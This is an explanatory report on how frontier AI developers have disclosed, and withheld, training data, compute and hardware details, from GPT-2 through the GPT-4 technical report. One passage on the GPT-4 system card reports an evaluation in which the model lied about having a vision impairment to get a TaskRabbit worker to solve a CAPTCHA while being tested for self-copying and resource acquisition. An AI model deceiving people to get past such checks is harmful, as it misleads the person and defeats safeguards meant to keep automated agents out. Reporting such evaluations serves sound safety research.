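# What frontier AI developers disclose about training data, compute and hardware, and what they leave out

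## What a technical report can say about how a model was trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, build the most capable ones, called frontier models. When a company releases one, it usually publishes a document describing how the model performed in tests and which risks the company looked for. Sometimes the company also explains what data, how much computation and which machines it used to make the model.

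### The documents

A technical report is a developer's own description of a model and its results, usually without peer review. It has no fixed form. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has more than 150 pages on a single open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), with chapters on data, training stages, computing infrastructure and safety, but other reports are far shorter.

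*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each model, because models were coming into use in hiring, medicine and policing with very little documentation of where they failed. The card would list the intended uses and break test results down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The template has a heading for training data, but the prompt beneath it begins "May not be possible to provide in practice". In that case, Mitchell and colleagues asked only for a minimum, such as how the data divide among the relevant groups. They also didn't expect a company to "reveal proprietary training techniques", so a card can omit the training recipe and still follow the original design.

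A system card describes both a model and the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. Frontier developers now use system cards mostly to report safety tests and mitigations.

A document's label is a poor guide to its contents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent release documents from five developers and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, Google's for Gemini 3 included sections on training data and architecture, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasized environmental footprint and fine-tuning. Such a comparison shows which topics a document covers but not how much a reader learns about them, since a section headed "Training data" can consist of one uninformative sentence.

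### What happens in training

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model takes in a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one (the forward pass). The training software compares the prediction with the token that follows, works back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

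Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how the model answers and acts. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training. For Beam, Reflection AI reports pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, then two phases of "midtraining", then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Figures like these are usable only because the developer names the stage for each one. The token count is for pretraining and the chip count is for reinforcement learning, so a calculation that combined them would be meaningless.

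Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, performed during training. Developers train models on accelerators, which are chips built for this sort of arithmetic. These are mostly GPUs, though Google uses its own TPUs. Accelerator-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.

No chip sustains the speed on its data sheet, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Engineers compute it, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) sets out, by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token requires and dividing by the hardware's peak FLOP per second. (MFU stands for "model FLOPs utilisation".)

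### The items, vague and usable

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a Stanford-led scoring of AI companies, has the most detailed list of what a developer might disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of which cover the resources that go into a model. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies 24 of the Index's indicators to pretraining and reprints the guidance for each. Under that guidance, one significant figure is enough for most quantities, but the figure must refer to the model in question and be in a unit a reader can work with.

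The table applies that standard to the main items. The figures on the right describe an invented model and are consistent with one another.

| Item | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and mixture | "Publicly available data" | Each main source by name, with its share of the tokens |
| Data size | "A very large corpus" | 10 trillion tokens of text, counting repeats |
| Data processing | "Filtered for quality" | Each filter, its purpose and how it works |
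| Model size and architecture | "A large transformer" (the standard design) | 100 billion parameters, all active for every token, with the number and width of the layers |
| Total compute | "Much more than the previous model" | 6 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, counted from parameters and tokens |
| Chip type and number | "Trained on TPUs" | 10,000 chips of a named type |
| Duration | "Several weeks" | 17 days, or 4.2 million accelerator-hours |
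| Compute provider | "Cloud infrastructure" | The name of the cloud company, or the developer's own cluster |
| Energy | "Efficient data centres" | 6 gigawatt-hours for the final run |
| Cost | "Millions of dollars" | $8 million in chip rental at $2 an hour, final run only |

"Trained on TPUs" does not meet the guidance's hardware criterion because it omits the number of chips. A company also gets no credit for naming the hardware it generally uses without saying what it used for the model in question. Developers should report training duration in both calendar time and hardware-hours, since three weeks on 50,000 chips is 100 times as many chip-hours as three weeks on 500.

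Data descriptions can be vague in more than one way. For the first Llama models, Meta listed seven sources with their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 15% from C4 (a cleaned extract of the same archive) and 4.5% from Wikipedia. For Llama 2, it described a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave percentages again, but by purpose: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. That breakdown shows what the data were for but not where they came from. As Islam and Zaman point out, naming Common Crawl as a source does not show which pages the developer kept or how it processed them, which is why processing is a separate item.

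The usual problem with compute, energy and cost figures is unclear scope. The Index has separate indicators for the compute of the final training run and for compute including experiments, and a cost figure may also cover either. Islam and Zaman gave Llama 3.1 no credit for its stated pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP because Meta did not explain how it had measured or estimated the number. That standard is severe, since readers can still learn the scale of the run from the figure alone. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a good example of an energy statement when it reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Wan and colleagues note that by 2025 the company no longer disclosed either amount.

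### Two ways to count the compute

Compute deserves closer attention than the other items because outsiders can calculate it from them. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the two standard methods, as does an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission wrote the annex because some duties under the EU's AI Act depend on a model's training compute.

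One method counts operations:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four.

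D, the number of training tokens, has to include repeated passes over the same data. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer has only 61 billion tokens of data but trains a model of 2.6 billion parameters on them 164 times, for about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A compute estimate based on the size of the dataset alone would be too low by a factor of 164.

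The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so P should be the number of active parameters. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. With 23.8 trillion tokens, the active count gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. The total count would give 7.2 × 10^25, more than twenty times too much. Outsiders cannot use the formula for such a model if the developer publishes only its total size.

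The formula also leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This omitted part grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Figures in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) show that, for one small model with about 7.5 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables and handling 8,192 tokens at a time, it adds 12.9 billion FLOP per token to the 45 billion that the factor of 6 accounts for. The proportion is lower in wider models at the same text length.

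The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Accelerator-hours combine the number of chips and the training time, so they can be used to estimate training compute without knowing how many tokens the developer used. The European Commission does this for a language model whose card gives 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. It converts the hours to seconds, multiplies by the chip's peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

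### Why the items hang together

Take the invented model from the table, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (close to that of an H100), and achieves 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second, and the run takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days.

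If the developer publishes only the hardware and the duration, the reader has to guess the utilisation. Ten thousand such chips running for 17 days could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a guess of 30% to 50% puts the compute between 4.4 × 10^24 and 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that contains the true value. If the developer also publishes the parameter count, the reader can estimate that the training data contained between roughly 7 and 12 trillion tokens.

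The accuracy of this reconstruction depends mostly on the guess about utilisation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, from Meta's report. Assuming 30% for that run would underestimate its compute by between a fifth and a third. Published values are also scarce. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in a study of what drives the growth of training compute.

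The peak speed can also mislead. A chip runs faster in lower-precision number formats, so its peak speed depends on the format as well as the type of chip. When a developer doesn't state the format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" speed, which applies only when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* notes that the sparse figure for NVIDIA's GB200 system is twice the dense one. Ordinary training calls for the dense figure, so using the sparse one doubles the estimate.

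Two correctly calculated estimates of a model's training compute can also differ because they include different things. Epoch AI counts the operations needed to train the final version of a model. For the largest models, the European Commission also counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but excludes failed experiments and safety evaluations. The Commission asks only that a developer's estimate be accurate to within 30% and that the developer document its assumptions.

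Even though these estimates are loose, a developer that wants to keep one number secret has to withhold several. To hide the training compute, it must withhold either the parameter count or the token count, and either the number of chips or the duration of training. It must also withhold chip-hours and any precise figure for energy or cost, because a reader can convert both to chip-hours. For example, $8 million at $2 an hour is 4 million chip-hours, and converting gigawatt-hours only requires knowing roughly how much power each chip draws. A developer that publishes its token count but wants to hide the size of its model must withhold much the same figures.

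Readers cannot, however, use the number of chips, the training time or the cost to work out which websites and books are in a training set, or how the developer filtered them. A developer can therefore publish every quantity in the table without revealing its data sources.

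## Reports that described their training, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, companies that built large language models normally published each model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Most also described where the text came from, at least in broad terms. Few released the text itself, and some never said how many chips they had used or for how long.

### Forms for models, datasets and papers

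Some of these habits came from academic publishing, where researchers were asking for better documentation. In 2018 Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, and Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a list of questions that the makers of a dataset answer in writing. The questions cover how the makers collected and cleaned the data, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and whether the makers will distribute it. In 2019 the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for papers. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the checklist as setting out what a reader needs to assess and repeat the research.

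These forms standardise the questions but don't guarantee informative answers. A developer can complete a datasheet truthfully by answering "No" to every question that asks for access, as DeepMind later did.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a much smaller version. The company said it was worried about malicious uses, such as generating misleading news articles. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, but it never released the training text.

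OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 but described the model fairly openly. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The text came from WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI did not disclose the training compute until its GPT-3 paper, a year after GPT-2, which gave only a rough figure of "tens of petaflop/s-days". One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the total was between about 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP.

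*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, reported that the model had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It also gave the batch size and learning rate, the same details for seven smaller versions, and the data mixture.

| Source | Share of the training mix | Passes during training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
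| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Because OpenAI published this much detail, a reader can check the numbers against each other, and one is slightly inconsistent. WebText2 has 19 billion tokens, so 2.9 passes come to about 55 billion tokens, or 18% of 300 billion, while the table gives 22%. The shares may count examples rather than tokens, or there may be a small error.

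Brown and colleagues also explained how they filtered Common Crawl. They trained a simple classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books apart from raw web pages, then kept mostly high-scoring pages, with some low-scoring ones for variety. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They removed near-duplicate documents as well.

The best-known gap is the two book collections, Books1 and Books2. The paper describes them only as "two internet-based books corpora", without naming titles, websites or licences. Together they supplied 16% of the training mix, or nearly 50 billion tokens. Readers can't tell from the paper whether GPT-3 was trained on a particular novel, or whether OpenAI had permission to use it.

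OpenAI did state the total compute, as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula C ≈ 6PD reproduces it, using the more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion that Brown and colleagues give in an appendix:

6 × 1.746 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

Brown and colleagues got their figure from the same formula, so the agreement confirms their arithmetic but provides no independent evidence about the training run. Their calculation left out attention, which they put at typically less than 10% of the total compute.

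An independent check would start from the hardware, but the paper gives few details about it. Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained on NVIDIA V100 GPUs in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. They didn't give the number of GPUs, the duration of training or the energy used. A reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI used a few thousand chips for months or many more for weeks.

Brown and colleagues were unusually frank in the GPT-3 paper about train-test overlap, which occurs when evaluation questions appear in the training data. They had tried to remove overlaps by searching for matching sequences of 13 words, but a bug made the filter miss some, especially in long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they marked every test example that shared a sequence of words with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. On PIQA, a test of common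 sense about physical objects, they flagged 29% of the examples, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.3% without them. For most tests the difference was close to zero. They left out several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained its Gopher model in November and December 2020. A year later, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gave the kind of hardware details that OpenAI had left out. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, using 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips for 920 hours at a data centre in Georgia.

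Rae and colleagues gave every term in their carbon calculation, so a reader can repeat it. The chips ran for 3.77 million chip-hours at an estimated 283 watts each. The data centre used 8% more electricity than its computers did, for a total of about 1,150 megawatt-hours. At 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that comes to 380 tonnes, the figure in the paper.

Compute is less tidy. There are three reasonable figures for Gopher:

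- 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP from the formula C ≈ 6PD.
- 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP in DeepMind's later paper on Chinchilla.
- 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP in the Gopher paper.

The highest figure includes work that the formula leaves out. To save memory, DeepMind's software discarded some intermediate results during training and recalculated them when needed. Rae and colleagues counted this repeated work, along with padding, because the chips performed it. They still called their number a lower bound, since it excludes development and interrupted runs. The highest figure is 25% above the lowest entirely because the two include different work.

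DeepMind didn't state Gopher's utilisation, but readers can calculate it from the other figures. Dividing 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP by the chip-hours gives about 37 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each chip, or 30% of the TPUv3's peak of 123 × 10^12. Rae and colleagues also reported that the chips spent 51% of their time on the main matrix multiplications, the largest share, and 17% on recalculating discarded results.

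DeepMind was much more guarded about the data. The training collection, MassiveText, had six parts: DeepMind's own web collection, MassiveWeb (48% of the text used in training), books (27%), news (10%), C4 (10%), GitHub code (3%) and Wikipedia (2%). Rae and colleagues gave the number of documents and tokens in each part, described the filters and completed a datasheet. In the datasheet, they answered "No" to whether the preprocessing software was available and to whether they would distribute the dataset. Asked how they had acquired the data, they replied that it was publicly available raw text, which doesn't identify a source for any of the 4 million books, published between 1500 and 2008.

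According to Gopher's model card, the intended users are DeepMind researchers, and DeepMind won't make the model public. Readers could learn a great deal about how DeepMind built Gopher, but they couldn't use the model or inspect its training text.

Published model sizes and token counts were useful to other researchers. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared five large models from several companies. Four of them, with 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens each. Developers had been making their models bigger without training them on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best balance between size and tokens for a given amount of compute. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a developer that doubles the size of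 its model should also double the training text.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. DeepMind trained both models on MassiveText, with the dataset's sources mixed in slightly different proportions for Chinchilla, and again kept the data and the model private.

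DeepMind disclosed Chinchilla's headline figures but did not publish the results of the individual training runs in a form that others could reuse. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), another group had to reconstruct part of that data before it could check how Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted their equations to the 400 runs. The group then disputed the confidence intervals in the original paper.

Google took much the same approach in 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, according to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024). It published the number of chips it used and introduced model FLOPs utilisation as a standard measure of how efficiently a developer uses its chips. Like DeepMind, it did not release the weights or the training text.

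### OPT and BLOOM

Two groups disclosed more in 2022. Meta built OPT-175B as a counterpart to GPT-3, with the same number of parameters. In *OPT* (2022), Meta said it was "disclosing all of the details involved in training OPT-175B" through its code and a logbook. It gave researchers access to the weights and released smaller models trained in a similar way.

Publishing the logbook was unusual, since it is the team's working record of the training run rather than a description written afterwards. It also contained facts that are hard to find elsewhere. Türkoğlu's study of release reports records no compute figure in the OPT paper. But *LLaMA* (2023), also from Meta, cites the logs when comparing OPT's energy use with that of the first Llama models. It assumes 34 days on 992 NVIDIA A100 chips, or about 810,000 chip-hours, which is enough for a compute estimate. Studies that cover only the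 main paper will miss disclosures of this kind.

Türkoğlu rates OPT's description of its data mixture as partial, meaning another team couldn't rebuild the mixture from it, so "all of the details" was an overstatement.

BigScience, a year-long international research workshop, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM for about three and a half months on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Its main contribution to disclosure was a separate paper, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which documents how the group created and curated 1.6 terabytes of training text in 59 languages. BigScience also released the processing tools and a large initial subset of the corpus, so outsiders could read much of BLOOM's training data, but it did not release the whole corpus at that point.

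BigScience also compared its model's energy use and emissions with those of similarly sized models. The figures below come from *BLOOM* (2022).

| Model | Electricity | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 MWh | 502 tonnes |
| OPT | 324 MWh | 70 tonnes |
| BLOOM | 433 MWh | 25 tonnes |

BLOOM used a third more electricity than OPT but caused only about a third of OPT's emissions, mainly because its electricity came from cleaner sources. A carbon figure is therefore a poor guide to training compute if the reader doesn't know how clean the electricity was, which is why Gopher's itemised calculation is more useful than a total in tonnes.

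The OPT entry of 324 megawatt-hours looks like an estimate, not a meter reading. It works out to 400 watts per chip, the A100's rated maximum, over the 810,000 chip-hours that Meta derived from the logs. GPT-3's emissions are even less certain because OpenAI's paper gave no figure. BigScience gives 502 tonnes, Meta's OPT paper 500 and DeepMind's Gopher paper 552, although all three cite the same 2021 study by David Patterson and colleagues.

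These totals cover only the final training run. Meta estimated that including experiments and comparison models would roughly double OPT's footprint. BigScience examined emissions from the workshop's other computing on Jean Zay and from running BLOOM for users, both of which most developers left out.

### How uneven the disclosure was

The best-known reports may make disclosure in this period look better than it was. Türkoğlu's study gives a broader picture, including nine reports from 2020 to 2022 on models whose code is in a widely used software library. Three of the nine gave the number of training tokens, and one described its data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. None gave the mixture, the token count and the compute together.

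Those counts are tentative because language models did the coding, no person has checked it, and the two main coders often disagreed about data mixtures. They found no usable description of the data in the report on GPT-NeoX, for instance, although EleutherAI, the research group that built it, had trained it on the Pile, a public dataset with its own paper. The coding understates what a determined reader could find, but it still supports the narrower conclusion that reports rarely contained a complete description themselves.

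OpenAI's documentation was also becoming less thorough before GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the series behind the first version of ChatGPT in late 2022, never had a main technical report. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) found its documentation scattered across research on human feedback, product announcements and model pages, and judged GPT-3.5 less transparent to researchers than GPT-3.

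The table compares the main models. Every developer disclosed its model's size, but no model has a complete set of entries. The most open model came from a publicly supported research project.

| Model | Parameters | Token count | Data sources | Compute and hardware | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Not given, only 40 GB of text | One collection, described | Rough total, a year later | Public, after a delay | Private |
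| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Given | Five, with shares, but the books unidentified | Total FLOP and chip type | Private | Private |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | Given | Six, with shares, but the books unidentified | Total FLOP, chips and duration | Private | Private |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | Given | Same collection as Gopher | Total FLOP | Private | Private |
| OPT (2022) | 175 billion | Given | Partly described | Chips and duration, through the logbook | Researchers only | Not released as a set |
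| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | Given | Documented in a separate paper | Machine, duration and energy | Public | Large subset public |

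## The GPT-4 technical report and its reception, March 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report looks like an academic paper, with an abstract, equations, appendices and a long reference list, but it contains almost none of the training details that OpenAI had published for GPT-3 less than three years earlier. OpenAI told readers that it was leaving these details out and explained why, whereas developers who had left out such details before had usually done so without comment.

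### What OpenAI withheld

In a two-paragraph section on the scope of the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for giving no further details about the model's size and architecture, its chips, its training compute, or how the company built the dataset and trained the model. The list ends with "or similar", so it could cover almost anything else about the training.

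Just before that sentence, OpenAI describes GPT-4 in general terms as a "Transformer-style" model pretrained on publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from other organisations. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer.

| Item | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
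|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with other dimensions | "Transformer-style" |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Data sources | Five, with shares, but the books unidentified | Public data and licensed data, with no names or shares |
| Data filtering | Method for selecting web pages | Method for removing erotic text |
| Total compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Withheld |
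| Chips | Type but not number | Withheld |
| Learning rate and batch size | Given | Withheld |
| Train-test overlap | Method and results | Method and results |

Readers can't calculate GPT-4's compute by either standard method because OpenAI withheld the parameter count, token count, number of chips and training time.

The footnotes, appendices and attached system card contain a few more facts. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Its pretraining data is mostly in English and mostly from before September 2021. OpenAI removed documents that its classifiers and word lists marked as likely to contain inappropriate erotic content. It also thanked Microsoft Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, for supporting the training. The staff credits are detailed enough to include a heading for "training run babysitting" and a named lead for dataset sourcing, but they don't identify the datasets or give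 the length of the run.

### The promise to tell third parties more

OpenAI followed the refusal by saying it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Silicon Republic and other news outlets repeated this promise when they covered the criticism.

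This promise is hard to check because OpenAI didn't say who the third parties would be, what they would see or by when, and didn't commit to publishing their advice. OpenAI could have kept the promise without any public record of it.

The best available evidence is Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the item-by-item record for GPT-4 in the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The scorers found no public disclosure of data size, data sources, training compute, training duration, number of chips or energy use. For most of these, they quoted OpenAI's sentence from March 2023 as the explanation. They also found no disclosed way for outsiders to inspect or search the training data. OpenAI earned credit for one of the seven compute indicators, the owner of the hardware.

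This record shows that the details were still not public in May 2024. It can't rule out a confidential briefing, and it doesn't cover anything OpenAI may have shared later.

According to the system card, OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts access to versions of the model to look for dangerous behaviour. People can do such testing without learning the model's size or what text it was trained on.

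### Test results and overlap checks

Much of the report covers GPT-4's performance. On a simulated bar exam, OpenAI reported a score around the top 10% of test takers, compared with around the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 70.0%. OpenAI also reported weak results. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and scored 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, which American students take for college credit.

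OpenAI also checked whether the test questions appeared in the pretraining data. It stripped spaces and symbols from both, searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared. It then recalculated the exam scores without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two results.

| Test | Questions flagged | GPT-4's score | Score without flagged questions |
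|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2 of 5 | Not available |

GPT-4 answered 64% of the flagged LSAT questions correctly and 84% of the rest, which is surprising because it should have done better on the flagged questions if it had memorised them. One likely reason is that the check covered the question or its accompanying passage and ignored the answer, so a match doesn't show that the model had seen the solution. OpenAI acknowledged that the check can also miss a question that appears in the training data with slightly different wording. OpenAI didn't run the check on the post-training data, which it considered too small to matter.

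These checks reveal more about the training data than the section on scope does. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally entered the data, so it dropped BIG-bench from its results. It had also deliberately added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, so it advised readers not to treat GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM-8K as the score of a model new to that kind of problem.

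OpenAI had published similar checks for GPT-3, and it kept this part of its disclosure practice for GPT-4. But outsiders couldn't repeat the checks for either model because they didn't have the training data to search.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

The most technical part of the report describes OpenAI's tests of whether it could predict how GPT-4 would turn out by using much smaller models trained in the same way. Developers want such predictions because a full training run is too expensive to repeat with different settings.

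The first quantity it predicted was loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A lower loss is better. OpenAI used a collection of its own computer code that it had kept out of the training data, measured the smaller models' loss on it, and fitted the equation

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however much compute the developer adds. Each of the smaller models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI extended the fitted curve to GPT-4's compute shortly after the big run began, without using any partial results from it, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

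Loss doesn't tell a user what a model can do, so OpenAI made a second prediction, about HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate for each problem, averaged the results and reversed the sign. It found that this number fell roughly as a power of compute:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

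where α and k are positive constants. The smaller models in this test used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report, and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

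Both results appear on graphs with training compute along the horizontal axis, which might seem to give away the number that OpenAI wanted to hide. It avoided this by labelling GPT-4's compute as 1 and the smaller runs as fractions of it. If G is GPT-4's compute in FLOP and x is a run's compute as a fraction of G, then C = Gx, and the loss equation becomes

L = (aG^b)x^b + c.

The curve has the same shape as before, with a different constant in front. A reader could estimate b, c and the product aG^b by tracing it, but couldn't separate a from G. The graph therefore shows how quickly the loss fell as compute grew, and would look the same whether GPT-4 had taken 10^24 FLOP or 10^26.

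Readers would need the absolute compute of only one smaller model to calculate GPT-4's total. For example, if a run plotted at one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute had used 10^21 FLOP, GPT-4 would have used 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI didn't give the parameters, tokens or compute of any of the smaller models.

The experiment is a real scientific result and useful for safety, since a developer that can forecast a model's abilities has time to prepare for them. But readers have to accept it on trust, because they can't see when OpenAI registered the predictions, and the code on which it measured the loss is private. OpenAI credits the accuracy to "infrastructure and optimization methods" that it doesn't describe.

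### The system card

OpenAI attached a system card to the report, citing Meta's earlier work on the format. The card is longer and more specific than the report's account of training, and it compares an early version of GPT-4 with the released version. OpenAI reported that its safety work made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but conceded that people could still get around the safeguards.

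The best-known test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. ARC examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money or other resources without human help. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and told the worker it had a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself, but this finding was preliminary because ARC couldn't train the model further for the task and never had the final version.

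The system card also discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that a release will push competitors to move faster and take less care. This discussion is the closest the document comes to evidence for OpenAI's safety reason for withholding details. OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how changes to the launch might affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3's. OpenAI also listed the informal transfer of know-how between scientists as something that can speed up AI development. It reported no forecast of the effect of withholding the model's size, compute or data.

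### OpenAI's reasons, as Ilya Sutskever gave them

OpenAI's report gives both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details, but doesn't say which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was clearer in interviews about their relative importance.

Sutskever spoke to MIT Technology Review an hour after the GPT-4 announcement, for *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why* (2023). He declined to explain what had made the model better and added, "It's pretty competitive out there."

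Sutskever gave a fuller answer the next day to The Verge, a technology news site. Vincent reports in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that Sutskever called both reasons, competition and safety, self-evident. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, but expected that to change as models became capable of doing a great deal of harm.

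In April, Sutskever said much the same at Stanford University when the interviewer asked whether safety or money had driven the decision. According to the transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he replied that current models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. "Right now, it is indeed the competitive phase," he said. He said safety would become the obvious and immediate reason in a later phase. He also argued that openness keeps a few companies from having sole control of a very powerful technology.

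The report's reference to "safety implications" suggests that publishing GPT-4's details would have been dangerous in March 2023. According to Sutskever, the danger lay mainly in the future, and OpenAI was then protecting its lead. OpenAI could have acted for both reasons, but the report's wording gave them equal weight, while Sutskever's account makes safety the weaker one.

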